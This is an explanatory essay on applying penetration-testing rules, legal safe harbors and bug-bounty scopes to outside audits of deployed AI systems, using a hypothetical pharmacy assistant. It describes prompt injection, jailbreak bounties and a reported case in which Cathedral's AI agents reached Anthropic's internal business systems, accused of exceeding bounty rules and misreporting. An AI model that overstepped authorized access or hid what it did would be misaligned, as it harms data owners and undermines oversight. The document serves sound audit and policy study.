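# Applying penetration-testing rules to outside audits of deployed AI systems

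## What a penetration test is, and what an outside audit of an AI system is

A penetration test is an authorized, simulated attack on a computer system. The testers look for weaknesses and then use them, within agreed limits, to show the owner what a real attacker could do. The practice developed in the late 1960s and 1970s, when the US government and its contractors sent teams to break into their own shared computers. The payment card industry's security standard now requires regular tests. *CHECK penetration testing*, a guidance page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the test to a medical check-up, which can find high blood pressure before it does damage.

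An outside audit of an AI system starts from a similar position. The auditor, an outside party who tests the system and reports on it, types requests into a product the public already uses and studies the responses. The auditor sees neither the model's weights (the learned numbers that produce its behavior) nor its training data. Demand for outside scrutiny of AI is growing. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Security testers have had decades to settle their rules, while AI auditors have had only a few years, so it is tempting to apply the testers'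 rules to AI audits.

### The four phases of a penetration test

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-115, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The guide treats other ways of dividing the work as equally acceptable.

During planning, the shop and the tester agree on rules and goals, and management gives written approval. No one tests the site yet. The shop might allow testing at night, put the payment company's servers off limits, and ask the tester to find out whether a stranger can read customers' orders.

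Discovery begins with the tester listing the site's pages and the software behind them. The tester then compares the software versions with public databases of known weaknesses. The tester also does some checks by hand, such as typing a stray quotation mark into the order-tracking box. This produces a database error, which suggests that the site inserts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query.

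In the attack phase, the tester checks whether the hint is right. The tester enters a database command in place of an order number, and the site returns a stranger's order. (This is called SQL injection, after the language of database queries.) One record is enough to prove the weakness, so the tester reads no more. The reply also contains the address of a staff login page that the public site never links to, so the tester goes back to the discovery phase to examine that page. Scarfone and colleagues include this loop in their scheme. They write that most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one.

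Testers keep logs and give interim updates during the other phases, then write a final report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and explains how to fix it. In this example, the fix is a few lines of code that make the site treat anything entered in the box as plain text. The tester then enters the same command again, and it no longer works.

### Neighboring kinds of test, and how much the tester sees

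People often mistakenly call a vulnerability scan a penetration test. A scan automatically compares a system with a list of known weaknesses and flags possible matches, many of which are false alarms. A penetration tester confirms that a weakness is real by exploiting it.

A red-team exercise imitates a particular adversary, often to see how the defenders respond. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat that imitation as its defining feature. The closest equivalent in SP 800-115 is covert testing, where senior management knows about the attack but the IT staff do not. A covert team normally gets in through the most basic vulnerabilities and does not try to list the rest. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticize how the term has narrowed in AI from a broad exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual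 models, which leaves out the users and surroundings those models interact with.

Bug bounties and disclosure programs have no end date. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. A disclosure program gives outsiders a place to send such reports, usually without pay. Neither commits anyone to examining the whole system, so a year without reports may mean that the system is sound or that nobody tried very hard to find flaws.

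A separate question is how much the tester can see. For ordinary applications, Scarfone and colleagues use "white box" for direct analysis of the source code, "black box" for tests of the running program without it, and "gray box" for a mixture. Testers also use the words more loosely, for how much the client tells them in advance. For AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a ladder on which each rung includes the one below:

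- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and analyze outputs.
- Gray-box access adds partial views of the system's workings, such as the model's written-out reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to possible words.
- White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the full internal activity of the model.

"Outside-the-box" access is a separate category that covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions of the model without its usual refusals.

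Black-box access limits what an audit can prove, but it has its own uses. Scarfone and colleagues recommend black-box methods for studying how components interact with each other and with users, because source code review misses defects in those interactions. Most auditors get only black-box access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described outside access as mostly the same as the public's, with deeper access in a few pilots. Since then key companies have committed to opening their operations to outside evaluators, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), but progress looks uneven. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

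### The layers of a deployed AI system

A deployed system is the product that people use, and the model is only one part of it. Sinha and colleagues point out that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the company that builds a product on someone else's model. The company that trained the model is the developer.

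| Layer | In the pharmacy's assistant | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial language model that the pharmacy rents from the developer | Its answers, after every other layer has had its effect; usually not the exact version |
| Instructions | Text from the pharmacy that sets the assistant's role and limits | Nothing directly, though the model sometimes repeats parts |
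| Filters | Checks on inputs and outputs, run by the developer, the pharmacy or both | A refusal or a blocked message, with no sign of which layer produced it |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as order lookup and prescription refills | Effects on the outsider's own account |
| Connected data | Customer records, stock lists, medicine leaflets | Whatever turns up in an answer |

These layers are less separate inside the system than a table makes them look. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes how instructions, customers' messages, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls often reach the model as one stretch of text. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document and hope that the model follows them, which is called prompt injection. The garden shop had a similar problem when its database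 treated a visitor's typing as a command. The shop had a reliable way to keep commands and typed text apart, but so far there is no equally dependable method for language models.

One model also reaches the public in many forms. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem, they need to know the model, version, access channel and user's location. An outside auditor may know only the system's web address.

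Suppose an audit of the pharmacy's assistant finds two problems. Finding A is a data leak. A customer who words a request in a certain way receives another customer's prescription details, probably because the order-lookup tool doesn't check who is asking. Finding B is unsafe dosing advice. The assistant sometimes recommends a dangerous dose to a customer who asks in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues have a word that covers both. A flaw, in their definition, is any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. If a customer takes the dose and falls ill, finding B has led to an incident. (If the auditor reads a real customer's record in order to prove finding A, the audit has arguably caused one too.)

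Longpre and colleagues define a "vulnerability" as conditions that may lead to an incident. They define "hazard" in the same words, because security professionals use the first term and safety engineers use the second. For sorting findings, it is more useful to define a security vulnerability narrowly, as a flaw that an attacker can exploit and that has a definable technical fix. Finding A fits this definition. Finding B is a behavioral flaw, which is a harmful or unreliable tendency in the model's output that can occur without an attacker. This distinction already determines where reports go. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the bounty forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take vulnerabilities, while OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content.

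### Three kinds of outside tester

A hired auditor works under a contract, for a fixed period, on a list of targets the client has approved. In security, the testers themselves often have to meet standards, such as those the NCSC's CHECK scheme sets for work on British government bodies and critical infrastructure. An invited bounty hunter accepts a company's public terms, chooses what to look at within them, and earns money only for valid reports. An uninvited researcher has no agreement with the company beyond the terms of service that every user accepts. They may face a lawsuit or a closed account unless the company offers a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who follow stated rules in good faith.

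Security practitioners wrote separate rules for penetration tests, bug bounties and uninvited research. Scarfone and colleagues wrote for an organization's own security staff and managers. Their template for rules of engagement, which set out how a test proceeds, ends with a page for both sides to sign. Bounty hunters follow the program's published terms. Uninvited researchers have nobody to sign an agreement with and rely on the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell the party who can fix the flaw, then publish after a fix or an agreed deadline.

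The AI debate often conflates different kinds of outside tester. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside safety assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles is time to fix findings before publication. An uninvited researcher owes the company nothing, so agreeing to such a delay is a concession, made to protect users. An assessor who needs the company's permission for access is in a weaker position to refuse the delay or argue about its length. A penetration tester's report normally stays with the client, so a delay followed by publication is more open than usual practice in that field. Whether the principle is strict or generous therefore depends on which kind of tester it is applied to.

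### Where model behavior differs from software

The command that opened the garden shop's database would have worked on every try until someone changed the code. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so its auditor constantly sees identical attempts produce different results. The pharmacy's assistant, for example, may answer a dosing question safely eight times and dangerously the ninth. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that evidence of a successful attack may therefore be probabilistic, and want test reports to state a success rate or the conditions under which the result recurs. Software testers occasionally have the same problem. A race condition, for instance, lets an attacker in only during the moment when a program holds extra privileges, and hitting that moment can take many tries.

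There is also no complete specification of what counts as wrong model behavior. The garden shop probably had no specification either, but it hardly needed one, since nobody disputes that strangers should not read each other's orders. The right behavior for a model is less clear. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" One of its examples is a person who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug, where the intention is harmless but the risk of unintended harm is high. For finding B, somebody has to decide whether it is a flaw to give a correct dose without a warning about liver disease, or to refuse to answer. A pharmacist and the pharmacy's lawyers could easily disagree about this.

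Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems also have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues observe, whereas small code changes often close ordinary security holes. Their example is doctored images that fool image classifiers, a problem on which researchers have made little headway in over a decade. New instructions or more training might make finding B rarer without removing it. Sinha and colleagues add that security has unfixable problems too, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet. The industry lives with these by blocking particular exploits, making attacks harder and adding other defenses. People dealing with AI flaws can draw on that experience, although such problems are exceptions in security.

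### Proposals to import security norms

Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cyber red-teaming and adopt its rules of engagement and coordinated disclosure. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, in which testers and owners agree on terms, and no scanning or vulnerability analysis. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. The gap between the two groups is wide, although published papers are an imperfect guide to practice because an author may leave out the contract.

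Sinha and colleagues describe the case against the merger. Its opponents hold that AI differs in kind from software, want separate disclosure centers and bounties, and fear that security's structure would stifle a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers target whichever part of a system is easiest to attack, whether or not it is AI. This is a good answer for finding A, but it barely addresses finding B, which involves no attacker.

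Allahbakhsh and colleagues instead broaden the definition of a penetration to include any feasible way to induce behavior that violates one of the system's operational objectives, provided the tester states what the adversary can do. If an attacker got the assistant to recommend an overdose, that would count even if no server was compromised. They also say that not every model error is a penetration, so finding B, as the customer encounters it, does not count.

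Brundage and colleagues envision broader audits, which cover whole companies and involve deep access to non-public information. In an appendix they look for lessons in six fields, from food safety to financial auditing, and Appendix E.5 covers penetration testing. Its main lesson is that audits for security and misuse risks should center on active, adversarial testing, because checklists miss what a creative attacker finds. This testing should supplement a company's own security work and focus on realistic attack paths and on what to fix first. Testers can think like attackers and still work with the company through several rounds of repair, which Brundage and colleagues prefer to a single pass or fail. They also warn that an easy break-in shows that defenses are weak, but a failed attempt does not show that they would hold against a stronger attacker.

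The appendix begins with hired experts, but its remaining lessons concern other people. Brundage and colleagues call legal safe harbors essential for good-faith researchers, though a tester with a signed contract already has permission. They recommend running bug bounties continuously alongside other testing, with payment based on impact and a clear expectation that flaws will be fixed quickly. They also want findings to become public eventually, after a private period for fixes, so that other companies can learn from them. In ordinary penetration testing, the client usually decides whether to publish. Each recommendation seems sensible for the tester it suits, but together they do not form one set of rules that a single auditor could follow. The call for adversarial testing also covers only security and misuse, which leaves out ordinary use, such as a parent asking the pharmacy's assistant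 about a child's dose.

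## Getting permission to test

The database command that the tester sent to the garden shop would have been a crime without the shop's approval. The main anti-hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, covers people who break into a computer without authorization and people who use limited access to reach information that is off limits to them. Victims can also sue for their losses. Good intentions are no defense, so testers rely on the written approval from the planning phase, which shows what the owner agreed to. A tester who strays onto a server outside the agreed list loses that protection.

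### Good-faith research under US law

Uninvited researchers have no such document. In May 2022 the Department of Justice gave them some protection by telling federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

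The department also ruled out charges for various trivial offenses, such as checking sports scores at work or using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* relates some of these exclusions to *Van Buren v. United States*. In that 2021 case, the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not exceed his authorized access when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The department wants prosecutors to focus on people who had no authorization at all, or who knew they were allowed into only one part of a computer and entered another part anyway, such as other users' emails.

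Finding A, the data leak, closely resembles that example. The auditor's customer account covers only the auditor's own prescriptions. The auditor first sees a stranger's record by accident, but then has to repeat the request deliberately to confirm the leak. A hired auditor therefore needs the pharmacy's written consent to this specific step, while an uninvited one depends on the good-faith exemption. For finding B, the unsafe dosing advice, the auditor only asks the assistant the kind of question customers ask every day. That work may not count as *security* research under the department's definition, but the auditor also has much less need of the exemption.

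The exemption is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and the Justice Department can replace it, as it did its 2014 policy in 2022. Companies can still sue under the CFAA because the change does not affect civil claims, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. How the exemption applies to AI is also unclear. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, pushed the department for guidance, CyberScoop reports.

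### Who can sign

A signature is valid only if the signer has the right to give permission. The garden shop can approve an attack on its own website but not on the payment company's servers. If it rents space on a hosting company's machines, it cannot approve anything that would affect the host's other customers. Outsiders can't always tell who owns a system. Until May, Anthropic ran a disclosure program that excluded any system owned or operated by a third party, even one at an Anthropic web address (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers had to follow the third party's disclosure rules instead.

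Some companies try to protect researchers from legal action by third parties. IBM promises that if a third party sues someone who followed its policy, IBM will make it known that it had authorized the work. Before GitHub shares the substance of a report with an affected third party, it gets that party's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher.

A deployer that rents its model can't authorize every test alone. The pharmacy can give permission to test its website and order-lookup tool, which is probably enough to investigate finding A. To study finding B, the auditor might send hundreds of dosing questions to the developer's model through the pharmacy's account, some of them worded to elicit a lethal dose. The pharmacy agreed to the developer's usage policy and can't waive it on the developer's behalf. If the developer mistakes the test for a customer planning to poison someone,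 it may suspend the account, which would shut off the assistant for everyone. The pharmacy should therefore check its contract and get the developer's written agreement before testing begins. An auditor who has only the developer's permission also needs the pharmacy's, since the pharmacy could still sue over its customers' records.

### Terms of service, account bans and filters

An auditor without a client can easily reach a public model, since anyone can open an account, but the terms of service restrict what the auditor may ask. Companies publish usage policies that list forbidden uses, and breaking one also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. This is hard to avoid if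 the same terms apply to everyone, because an auditor has to ask a model how to make a poison to find out whether it will explain. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) adds that bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" can also deter research if read broadly.

For most researchers, a ban is probably a more realistic threat than a lawsuit, because the company can impose it at once without going to court. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers have already lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. (Their source is an article co-written by Reid Southen, who is also one of the proposal's 23 authors.) A banned researcher may also lose access for unrelated projects. In informal discussions, the authors and their colleagues described people choosing tamer topics or sharing results only with close contacts. These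 accounts come from people who wanted the rules changed, not from a survey of the field, but the risk of a ban does give researchers a reason to be cautious. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) contrasts their situation with that of security researchers, for whom Congress has encouraged companies to offer bounties and protection.

If an automated filter blocks a single harmful request, the block is a legitimate test result, because an ordinary user would meet the same filter. But if a company restricts the auditor's whole account after fifty suspicious messages, later results no longer show what an ordinary customer would see. The auditor usually can't tell who imposed a block, and so may not know whose permission they still need.

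### Anthropic's safe-harbor clause, line by line

Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026 contains a two-sentence safe harbor. The first sentence makes it conditional on the researcher making a good-faith effort "in our sole determination", so Anthropic decides whether its own promise applies. The policy softens this a little by saying that Anthropic will "generally presume" good faith in people who follow its research guidelines. A hired tester would readily accept most of these guidelines, such as keeping no data and staying out of other people's accounts. But they also require researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which is awkward because researchers want a safe harbor mainly for cases where they aren't sure what the law allows.

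To qualify for the safe harbor, the work must also be an effort to research and disclose *vulnerabilities* in accordance with the policy. Anthropic limits the program to its infrastructure and code, which leaves out jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It invites reports on those by email but does not say whether the safe harbor covers the work behind them. Read literally, the policy would not protect someone who tested Anthropic's model Claude for dosing errors.

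Anthropic promises that it "will not pursue any legal action" because of the research or its responsible disclosure. The clause doesn't mention accounts, so Anthropic could ban a researcher without breaking this promise.

Unlike IBM's policy, the clause also doesn't describe the research as "authorized." This could matter under the CFAA, because a promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, whereas a prosecutor has little left to charge if the owner authorized the access. A public invitation to test may well amount to authorization anyway, but a cautious researcher would rather have it in writing. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies that run bounties, adds that clear authorization may help distinguish a researcher's access from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. The pharmacy would care about this distinction if an auditor saw a stranger's prescription.

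The clause's first sentence ends with an exception for Anthropic's own legal obligations, which presumably lets the company answer a subpoena or make a legally required report. The second sentence requires disclosures to be unconditional and free of extortion or threats, much as the Justice Department does.

Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The old version still applies to vulnerabilities that a researcher has already disclosed, but someone halfway through a study has no such assurance.

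### Proposals for broader protection

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. The company could keep impostors out by letting trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or by offering a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended. Both commitments would cover any output that a company's terms forbid, so they would extend to much behavioral research.

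Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of the seven developers it examined offered comprehensive protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticized Meta and Anthropic for reserving "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Anthropic kept that phrase in its May 2026 policy. OpenAI, by contrast, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

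*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a larger group of 34 authors, offers companies legal language to adopt, along with plans for flaw reports and a center to coordinate them. Its central commitment, as Longpre and Appel summarize it, is that a company should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher violated the company's rules of engagement. This improves on "sole determination" because a company that wanted to sue would have to point to a broken rule, and a judge or journalist could check whether the researcher had broken it.

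In January, HackerOne (2026) turned similar ideas into a standard product, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It already had a Gold Standard Safe Harbor for conventional security research. The new one covers tests of model behavior, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards, so an auditor could use it for finding B. In its guide, HackerOne writes that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. It adds that the two sides should look to best practices if they disagree.

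Companies don't have to adopt either safe harbor. HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard by default for new programs, but each company has to select the AI version itself. Selecting it does not change which systems are in scope. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's old disclosure program lists it as protected by the Gold Standard, even though Anthropic's own text gave Anthropic sole discretion to decide what counted as good faith. In the record of the current bounty, both safe harbor fields are blank, which may mean that Anthropic has adopted neither or only that nobody filled them in.

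*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states, four of which are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None creates a new offense for researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced model. The analysis concerns people who use a model to test other systems, but an AI auditor may well do this too, for instance by having one model write attacks on another.

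Disclose.io expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly, through the developers' filters. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission. Most of the bills apply only to disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No authorized test causes nearly that much harm, but developers would have to restrict the underlying capability, which testers use as well as criminals.

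Disclose.io calls this an inference and acknowledges that developers refused such requests before the bills were drafted, so it would be hard to measure how much the bills add. It prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization. Under that definition, an authorized test is not a cyberattack, although the developer may still treat it as misuse.

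### The case against broad protection

Under the proposal, as summarized by the Knight First Amendment Institute, protection would depend on whether researchers obeyed the law and followed disclosure rules, which others could judge after the fact. This is meant to answer the worry that people who want harmful output would claim to be researchers. Someone who extracted a recipe for poison and took no reasonable steps to report it would not be protected. According to the same summary, strict terms also discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that malicious users exploit anyway.

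This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for decisions about accounts. By the time a case reaches court, there is usually some evidence of what the person did with the output. A filter has to decide immediately, and if it lets a would-be poisoner get a recipe, a later finding of bad faith can't undo that. The paper acknowledges that telling researchers from malicious users is the hard part of a technical safe harbor. It suggests that somebody may need to review exemptions in advance, or at least after a suspension that looks unfair, with help from independent third parties. Advance review tends to favor researchers with connections. It still seems justified for the most dangerous subjects, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary dosing questions, which the pharmacy's customers ask all day.

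Another objection is that a public safe harbor usually doesn't settle who pays for harm a researcher causes. Suppose a researcher investigating finding A copies a thousand prescriptions to a laptop and then loses it. The pharmacy has to notify its customers, and it may be unable to recover the cost if it has promised not to sue. A hired tester's contract can settle in advance who would pay.

This gap is smaller than it looks. The promise is conditional, so a researcher who takes a thousand records when one would have been enough breaks the rules and loses the protection. The pharmacy can waive only its own claims, so its customers could still sue the researcher. The difficult case is a researcher who follows every rule and still does damage, perhaps with a test message that unexpectedly cancels a stranger's refill. Making the company bear that loss seems fair if it invited the test, but is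 harder to defend if a law forced it to offer the safe harbor.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic and an outside tester, Cathedral, disagreed in public about whether Cathedral had followed the rules. Cathedral is a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. It was working under Anthropic's public program for outside researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' business software, and the route did not involve Claude. By Cathedral's account, they reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages about advanced models.

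Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day. The fullest account of the disagreement, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), is in Chinese and draws on the *Washington Post*. According to this report, the researchers reached some business contact details and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the AI systems' code or the model weights. Anthropic also informed federal officials, which a company can do even if it has promised not to sue.

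Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, of not accurately disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research, and that it notified the software vendors. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. His assessment supports Cathedral on the importance of the finding but doesn't establish whether it followed the rules. Neither company is neutral, because Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

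Press coverage does not make clear which rules Anthropic had in mind, and the two accounts may be compatible. Under Anthropic's guidelines, researchers may exploit a flaw as far as is "minimally required" to prove it, but should avoid accessing stored information "unless such access is inadvertent". A tester who deliberately opened one salary record as proof could claim to have followed the first rule but would have broken the second. The vendors' software may also have been a problem. Anthropic's old disclosure program excluded third parties' systems. The current policy does not repeat that exclusion, although it describes the program as focused on "our infrastructure and code". In any case, Anthropic could not have authorized attacks on the vendors' systems.

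Under its own safe harbor, Anthropic would decide whether Cathedral acted in good faith. HackerOne would have the two sides refer to best practices, which Cathedral already claims to have followed. The 2025 proposal would require evidence that a rule was broken. Most of that evidence would probably be in the two companies' logs, and it is unclear who would examine them impartially. This was also a fairly conventional intrusion, and everyone agrees that outsiders should not browse salary records. An auditor who had sent a chatbot four hundred questions about overdoses would find it harder to show that fewer would not have been enough.

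## Deciding what the test covers

Permission to test is of little use until both sides agree on what it covers. Security testers record this agreement in a scope, which lists what they may attack, what they must leave alone and which findings count.

The garden shop's scope might fit on one page. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to identify the authorized systems by network address and, if possible, to list the forbidden ones by name. Their example of a forbidden system is a payroll database that the organization can't risk disrupting. The plan also describes the permitted techniques in some detail. If the testers may crack passwords, for instance, it specifies whether they will copy the password file or capture passwords as they cross the network. Prohibitions should leave "no room for interpretation". The plan also gives the hours of testing and the addresses of the testers' machines,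 so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack.

Bounty programs publish much the same information for strangers. Google lists web domains such as google.com, youtube.com and waymo.com. Anthropic makes bounty hunters open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their handle to every request. It excludes phishing, physical break-ins and attacks that overload its servers.

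### Why a model also needs a list of behaviors

An auditor who has the web address of the pharmacy's assistant knows which system to test, but not which replies would count as flaws. The auditor therefore also needs a list of behaviors to test and, for each one, a criterion set in advance for what counts as a violation.

Even for conventional software, the test rules sometimes need to define what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has a mode in which it can edit any file in its working folder without asking first, and other programs may then run those files. Anthropic's bounty policy classes this as the user's responsibility, not as a vulnerability. A researcher could reasonably have argued the opposite, so it helps to settle the point before anyone spends a week on it.

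Invitation-only programs for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, already define their scope by behavior. In a program that ran until May 18, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was protected by filters Anthropic had not yet released. The program covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that "consistently" bypasses the safety measures across "many topics", which leaves some room for argument. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered only ChatGPT agent, was stricter and required a single prompt to get answers to all ten of a set of biological and chemical questions. That criterion is easy to judge, but a prompt that got only the three most dangerous answers would not meet it.

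Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how their company, Scale AI, prepares tests that it sells to AI developers and others. The testers list what they will test, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. They also write scoring rules, because otherwise two reviewers can disagree about whether anything went wrong in the same conversation. Graders score the user's request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the same request look more malicious than a harmless reply does. They then judge how much closer the whole conversation brought the user to causing harm, since an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

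The same order of grading would suit finding B, the unsafe dosing advice. A grader should write down what the customer told the assistant about age, weight and other medicines before looking at the dose. Otherwise, a confident, well-written answer may lead the grader to overlook the detail that makes it dangerous.

### What current bounties leave out

Anthropic's general bounty simply leaves out problems with what its models say, and sends reports of them to a separate mailbox.

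Google's line is harder to follow. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version from March 2025, divide prompt attacks into four categories and accept three:

- hidden instructions that change a victim's account or property without the victim seeing them;
- instructions injected into a tool whose response directly affects decisions about users;
- extraction of the product's own instructions, if they contain sensitive information.

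The fourth category is false or forbidden content that someone generates "in your own session", which includes jailbreaks and hallucinations. In October 2025 Google introduced a dedicated AI program that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But the program pays for attacks that alter a victim's data or leak it without approval, so an injection that does either presumably qualifies. Longpre and colleagues still gave the count as three out of four in June 2026. Both sets of rules focus mainly on harm to someone other than the person typing.

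OpenAI has moved further than the other two. TechTarget reported in 2023 that OpenAI's original bounty excluded the content of model responses unless it also had a verifiable security impact. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least 50% of the time, and of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material. SecurityWeek reports that the rules also cover design flaws that could lead to material harm, and list products such as the Atlas browser and Codex. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

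Finding B fits none of these terms well. Anthropic would send it to the mailbox. Google would exclude it as inaccurate content in the customer's own session. That exclusion makes sense for a jailbreak, where the user causes the problem, but in finding B the tablets could harm the customer who asked about them. OpenAI's case-by-case clause comes closest to covering it, since a dangerous dose is a direct path to harm, but there may be no discrete fix. Finding A, the data leak, is a textbook vulnerability, but a developer's bounty probably wouldn't cover it either, because the faulty order-lookup tool belongs to the pharmacy.

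### Whether the exclusions are reasonable

OpenAI argued in 2023 that safety issues in a model are not separate bugs that its engineers can fix directly. Google likewise thinks a reward program is the wrong format for content problems, and prefers that users report them through the buttons in its products and include details of the model and context.

The volume of reports is also a problem. Almost anyone can get a false statement out of a language model in an afternoon, and a company that paid for each one would soon have more reports than its staff could read. Anthropic kept its 2025 jailbreak program invite-only so that it could give timely feedback. Bounties normally control the cost by paying once for each underlying cause, as Anthropic's general program does. That works when several reports lead to the same line of code, but when a model gives wrong doses for ten medicines, it's hard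 to tell whether the errors share a cause.

The objection to these exclusions is that they leave out the behavior users most need someone to test. Researchers who work for money will look for the flaws that earn rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports much larger rewards for security flaws but no widening of what qualifies. A separate mailbox helps only if somebody answers it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who says that the company ignores emails about its models' errors and that a jailbreak still works. This is one person's account, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats reports in general.

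The exclusions seem defensible for bounties, which pay per item and so need countable items, but they are a poor guide for an audit. A hired auditor is paid the same whether a problem has one cause or ten, and can report how often it occurs even if nobody knows how to fix it. Dosing advice particularly needs auditing because it is too diffuse for an open bounty and not catastrophic enough for the invitation-only programs on weapons.

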